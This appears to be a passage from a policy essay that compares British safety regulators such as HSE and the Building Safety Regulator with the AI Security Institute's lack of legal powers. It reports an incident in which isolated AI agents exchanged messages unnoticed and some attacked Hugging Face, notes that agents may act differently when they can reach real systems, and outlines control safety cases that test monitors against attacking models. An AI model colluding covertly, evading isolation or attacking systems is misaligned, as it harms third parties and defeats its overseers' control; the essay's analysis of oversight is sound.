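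Two features of the new arrangements call for caution. First, BSR set itself a minimum approval rate of 65% for 2026. A target for speed is reasonable, but a target for approvals gives staff a reason to pass doubtful designs. Second, the new sponsor is also the department that has promised 1.5 million new homes. While the change was under discussion in 2025, the building safety minister, Samantha Dixon, told the committee that the 2022 Act protected BSR's independence and that ministers could not override it. The department can still influence BSR through its budget and appointments, as the energy department can with ONR. New high-rise homes awaiting approval made up only about 2.5% of the housing target in August 2025, which limits the department's incentive to press for approvals nationally, though the effect on London is much larger.

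Gateway 3 will be a better test of the higher approval rate, because inspectors will then see whether the finished towers match the approved designs. By November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 under the new system had reached final assessment, although 24,689 homes were under construction. BSR has promised to publish figures on enforcement. If many towers fail at gateway 3, or inspectors find serious faults during construction, the higher approval rate will look like a mistake.

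### Was HSE the wrong host?

Critics of HSE have a reasonable case. BSR was one item on the agenda of a board that also oversaw factories, farms and chemicals. BSR carried out the housing department's policy while HSE answered to the Department for Work and Pensions, so neither minister was fully responsible when things went wrong. HSE uses its own specialists to judge offshore safety cases, but for high-rise buildings it depended on people it could not direct, and it took 22 months to replace that system for new buildings.

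The case against blaming HSE is stronger. Any regulator would have faced the same small pool of inspectors, late regulations and poor applications, and the law would have required it to approve the same minor works. HSE had trouble recruiting specialists even for its older duties, so it probably could not have hired enough building inspectors in 2023 without the extra money and temporary contracts that came two years later. Approval times for new buildings roughly halved after BSR got its own team, while it was still part of HSE.

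Even after that success, there may still be too few specialists. An inspector who joins BSR leaves a council or private firm, and may stop checking the lower buildings where most people live. The government gave £16.5 million to help replace inspectors who were working for BSR, but training new ones takes years. HSE's main mistakes were its choice of operating model and its slowness to abandon it. A new body would probably have made both mistakes unless it had begun with its own staff, and it would also have had to build an organisation.

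### A single construction regulator

The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in 2024, recommended replacing a fragmented system with one regulator for the whole construction industry. The government accepted this in February 2025 and consulted on its plans until 20 March 2026, receiving 184 responses, according to MHCLG's *Progress report May 2026* (2026). That summer it confirmed that it would seek new legislation and use BSR as the foundation for the single regulator, according to FIA's *Government Sets Out Next Phase of Building Safety Reforms*.

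The government has not decided whether to make BSR the regulator of construction products, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026), although combustible products were as much a part of the Grenfell disaster as the failure to check them. Developers of buildings under 18 metres can still choose who checks their work. The Building Control Independent Panel, which the government set up after the inquiry, concluded that nobody designing the system from scratch would let them do so. Ministers accepted its diagnosis but said that reform would have to be proportionate and carefully sequenced.

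The panel's criticism is sound, and a national service would remove the commercial pressure on inspectors. But one regulator would then have to staff many more projects. Ministers should follow the committee's advice to wait until BSR meets its deadlines, and should expand its remit only as fast as the country trains inspectors. If they move sooner, the delays that began with a few hundred towers could spread to ordinary houses.

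## AI safety institutes compared with HSE

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most powerful AI models, often before release. Its work is roughly comparable to that of HSE's laboratory at Buxton, which examines things such as broken chains and stone dust. But AISI has no inspectors and no legal power to enter a company's premises, order a change to a model or stop a release.

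In October 2026 the AI minister used the history of factory inspection to explain the government's approach in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833, and concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise. The precedent also supports giving those institutions legal powers, which he did not ask for. The four inspectors could enter any working mill, make rules for it and punish its owner as magistrates.

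### What AISI does and how it gets access

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said it would not be a regulator. The United States and Japan soon set up similar institutes, also without powers over companies. AISI still calls itself a research organisation, and its website lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ministers abolished in 2026. Narayan said AISI had over a hundred technical experts. HSE's science division is much larger, but it covers every kind of workplace hazard.

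The October 2026 budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than half of HSE's government grant for 2024/25, though the new money may have to last several years.

AISI tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months.

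All of this depends on companies lending AISI their models and on the US government allowing it. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from using the newest American models. AISI had resumed testing by October, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The UK government's announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), credits work with both the developers and the US government.

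Some developers have promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge. Evaluators inside a company could see how it trains and tests a model, which AISI cannot learn from the finished model. But the company can end the arrangement when it likes, and may be most tempted to when the evaluators find something serious.

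### What Parliament may change

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Commons business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models or halt unsafe development. It wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. AISI would supply technical evidence but stay separate from the regulator.

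Ministers have so far preferred to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and water. When Narayan announced his plans, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government tabled a clause on AI incidents a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

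Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. On her reading, the law could cover a developer because a British energy company uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself). One MP wanted the minister to name a case that the clause would cover, and he replied that he might need to answer by letter. The later regulations may settle this, but neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to stop a release.

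The government resisted other proposals. Lord Tarassenko tabled amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which ministers opposed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers also rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a "kill switch".

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also plans to seek international agreement on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government still had to pass the cyber bill, and companies could still refuse AISI's offer.

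### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has gone further, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

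| | HSE inspector | European Commission | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Can enter without a warrant and compel answers | Can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | Relies on the developer's consent |
| Ordering a change | Improvement notice | Can require compliance or measures to reduce a systemic risk | No power |
| Stopping an activity | Prohibition notice, with immediate effect if necessary | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power |
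| Penalty for refusal | Unlimited fine and up to two years in prison | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission is likely to act more slowly than an HSE inspector, who can act on an honest opinion. To require measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It must consult a board of national representatives before that evaluation, and may first hold a structured dialogue with the company.

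### AI at work under the 1974 Act

HSE has no separate AI law to enforce. When its board discussed AI in January 2026, it heard that employers must identify and manage workplace risks from AI, as the 1974 Act already requires for other equipment. According to HSE's minutes, the board was also assured that inspectors are competent to judge this because policy, science and regulation are in one organisation. The claim is plausible, but the minutes contain no figures for inspections that involved AI.

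The discussion followed a detailed review of HSE's scientific work on AI by the board's science quality group, which praised the scientists' expertise and recommended ways to build on it. That work includes HSE's work on standards for people-detection systems, which HSE included in its 2026 science review.

Suppose a warehouse fits its forklift trucks with cameras that use AI to stop the truck when someone is in the way, but the cameras fail to recognise workers who are crouching. An inspector can forbid the use of the trucks until the warehouse separates them from people on foot. The inspector does not need to understand the software, because a test with a crouching dummy would reveal the fault.

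The 1974 Act might also cover some AI developers. A company in London whose experiments could physically injure the public would seem to fall under the Act's duty to protect people outside the workforce. The Act would be much harder to use against a developer whose model leaks data or writes malicious code, because the duty covers only health and safety and the Act has very limited reach abroad.

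### A general duty on developers

Parliament could give AI developers a similar duty to reduce the risks of their models so far as is reasonably practicable. Goal-setting law would suit a technology that changes fast and companies that can afford to argue their case. The argument for putting the burden of proof on employers is that they know their own plant best, and it is even stronger for a company that has trained a model in secret.

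It is hard to decide what the duty requires. For example, a safeguard might cost £50 million a year and make a disaster that would kill 10,000 people less likely. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, preventing the disaster is worth £20 billion. If the safeguard lowers the annual chance of the disaster by one in 100, it is worth £200 million a year, so the developer must clearly add it. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it is worth £200,000 a year, and the developer could refuse because the cost is 250 times the benefit.

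A competent expert might choose either figure. An offshore inspector can ask how often fire sprays failed their tests, but nobody has a comparable record for disasters caused by AI.

HSE usually avoids such calculations by comparing a firm with established good practice. AI has no settled standard of good practice for the most dangerous capabilities. AISI's directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Under a burden of proof like section 40's, a developer might then be unable to show that it had done enough. Depending on how strict it was, a court could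 convict almost any developer or accept whatever the industry already did.

A code of practice, even an imperfect one, would help because developers could follow it and inspectors could cite it. The EU published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

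### Rights of entry when the model is abroad

An inspector would learn little from entering an AI company's offices, and would need the model itself, preferably in a version without its safeguards, along with the training plans and records of what its agents had done. In July 2026 some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged about 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, leaving the evidence in the logs.

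Former employees told the business committee that contracts and financial pressure discourage staff from reporting concerns. If an AI safety institute had the power in section 20 of the 1974 Act to compel answers, and its protection for the person who gives them, an engineer would have a safer way to speak than resigning and talking to the press.

Location is a greater obstacle. HSE can board any oil platform in British waters, whoever owns it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the other leading American developers keep only part of their staff in Britain, and their models may be trained anywhere, including in Texas data centres that a British inspector could not enter.

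Britain could instead make access a condition of selling there, as the EU in effect does. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A condition of sale would not cover a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and sells nothing in Britain. American companies could not meet it if their government again forbade them to share a model with foreign testers.

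### Stop orders and the "kill switch"

Prohibition notices stay in force during an appeal because suspending one by mistake could lead to a death. The same reasoning supports keeping a stop order in force during an appeal if the AI model might help someone release a pathogen. EU law already has a similar rule, under which a company that challenges a Commission decision in court must obey it in the meantime unless the judges suspend it.

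Ministers rejected the kill switch, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at a software company, adds that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a general shutdown would do more damage than most incidents. It also argues that no emergency shutdown would have prevented this year's attacks by AI agents, which came from poorly configured tests. It correctly cites Article 55 of the EU Act as an approach with no kill switch, but Article 93 allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn.

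These objections count against a single national switch, but HSE's notices are much narrower. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw stops the saw and lets the rest of the factory carry on. The equivalent for a badly isolated test would be an order to stop that test until the developer disconnected it from the internet. The inspector would first need access to find the fault.

The best time for a stop order is before a model is released. The business committee heard that some models cannot be reliably recalled once people have copied them widely, so a notice served then would come too late. Refusing a release also disrupts no hospital or business, because none relies on the model yet.

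A mistaken order to stop work that delayed a developer by a few weeks could cost it far more than a closed stairway cost Chevron, but the mistake might be easier to correct. Both sides could keep an exact copy of the disputed model and test it for the appeal. The tests would not be conclusive, because an agent may behave differently when it can reach real systems. In Anthropic's incidents, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation when they were connected to the internet.

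### Safety cases for models

AI researchers have studied safety cases more than any other part of the offshore and nuclear systems. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. They noted that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and thought both companies and governments could use them for AI. They acknowledged that much work remained before safety cases could substantially influence decisions.

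Researchers at AISI and elsewhere then tried to write safety cases. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) produced a template for the simplest argument, that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each, and shows that the model fails them. After the attack on Hugging Face, developers of the strongest models can hardly rely on that argument for hacking. Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a harder argument, that monitoring and other controls would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. To support it, a separate team makes a model attack the controls, and the developer measures how often the attacks succeed.

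Some of the conditions HSE works under also exist in AI. A handful of developers make the most capable models, so a regulator could get to know them as ONR knows its operators. These developers have the staff to write a serious safety case, and writing one might teach them something about their own systems. A regulator with AISI's skills could also test some of the claims directly, whereas an offshore assessor has to send someone out to the platform.

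Safety cases for AI would rest on weaker evidence than offshore safety cases did. Engineers already knew in 1993 how long a steel wall resists a fire, and could burn one to check. If AISI is right about current safety techniques, a regulator would have to either refuse every safety case for a much more capable model or accept arguments it knew were poor. Refusing might be correct, but ministers would have to defend the refusal while the same model was on sale abroad.

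The other problem is speed. The Building Safety Regulator now takes about 20 weeks to approve a new tower. In that time, by AISI's measurements, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would roughly double. Developers also alter models after release, and the business committee wants any material change in capabilities or safeguards to trigger a reassessment. Offshore operators have a similar duty, but they make changes such as adding a compressor far less often than AI companies update their software.

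The EU chose a lighter version. Developers that sign the safety part of its code must send the Commission a report explaining why they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. They do not have to wait for approval, which avoids a queue but leaves each developer to decide when its model is ready.

### A laboratory without inspectors

AISI is the closest match to the HSE model. The experts' assumptions were wrong at King's Cross and Buncefield, and the same could easily happen with AI. AISI can test one company's claims with methods it has used on another's models, which no developer can do for its rivals.

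Inspectors can take samples, such as a chain or dust, for testing at HSE's Buxton laboratory. AISI has no inspectors, so it can test only the version of a model that the developer supplies, for as long as the developer allows. It also cannot make the developer act on its findings, so a serious result may lead only to a private conversation with the company.

Pay is a harder problem for AISI than it was for HSE's nuclear inspectorate, which left the civil service partly because of pay. AI companies offer their best researchers many times a civil servant's salary, and no regulator could match that. AISI has still recruited over a hundred experts, some of whom presumably wanted to work on public safety or to see models from several companies. It might lose some of them if their work changed from research to checking paperwork, which is an argument for hiring separate staff for that.

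### Who would pay

Charging every operator, as the nuclear and offshore regulators do, would suit a small group of rich AI developers better than Fee for Intervention. If six of them shared the £120 million that the budget added for AISI, each would pay £20 million, a modest sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Charging them all would also avoid the suspicion that inspectors look for breaches to raise money.

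AISI could hardly charge for tests that a developer is free to refuse, so the fees would need a legal basis. Even then, ONR's fees do not cover research on technology it does not yet regulate, and AISI mainly studies the next generation of models, so the government would still have to pay for that work.

### Would powers cost AISI its access?

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, and as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Opponents of giving it powers fear that companies would stop sharing unreleased models with a body that could use the results against them. British railways offer some support for this fear, since one argument for a separate accident investigator was that witnesses were cautious with a body that might prosecute them.

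Smith also argues that Britain has a weak bargaining position because it depends on American and Chinese models and needs quick access to them for its own cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She expects Britain to wait longer if regulation gets heavier.

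The figures are less alarming than she suggests. Even in the EU, about nine releases in ten arrived on time, and 7% were late in Britain, which had no law on AI models, so some of the delay must have other causes. But the research could not yet show how companies would respond to the Commission's enforcement powers.

One argument for enforcement powers is that inspectors told the Robens committee that persuasion works better with a threat behind it. Operators of oil platforms, railways and nuclear sites still share detailed plans with regulators who can shut them down, because they cannot operate otherwise. According to Fingleton's nuclear review, however, some operators had stopped proposing cheaper methods for fear of annoying ONR, so powers may get regulators documents without making operators frank.

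Voluntary access has also proved less secure than its defenders assume. AISI lost it in 2026 because of a decision in Washington, not any threat of British regulation. A legal right of access might not have helped, because American companies would still have had to obey their own government. Britain needs an agreement between governments more than inspectors to solve that problem.

As a compromise, the business committee proposed keeping AISI as a scientific body and giving the powers to a separate regulator. This would let AISI's researchers keep working with developers, but it would again separate inspectors from scientists, a division Robens wanted to end. A new AI regulator without its own experts would have to borrow AISI's, much as the Building Safety Regulator at first borrowed fire officers and engineers.

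Separating AISI from the regulator would also do little to make developers frank unless the law limited what AISI could pass on. A developer that knows its test results will reach the regulator has the same reason to be guarded as if the two were one body. Parliament could protect what engineers tell AISI in confidence, as the law does for rail investigators, while requiring AISI to report to the regulator any test result that shows a serious danger.
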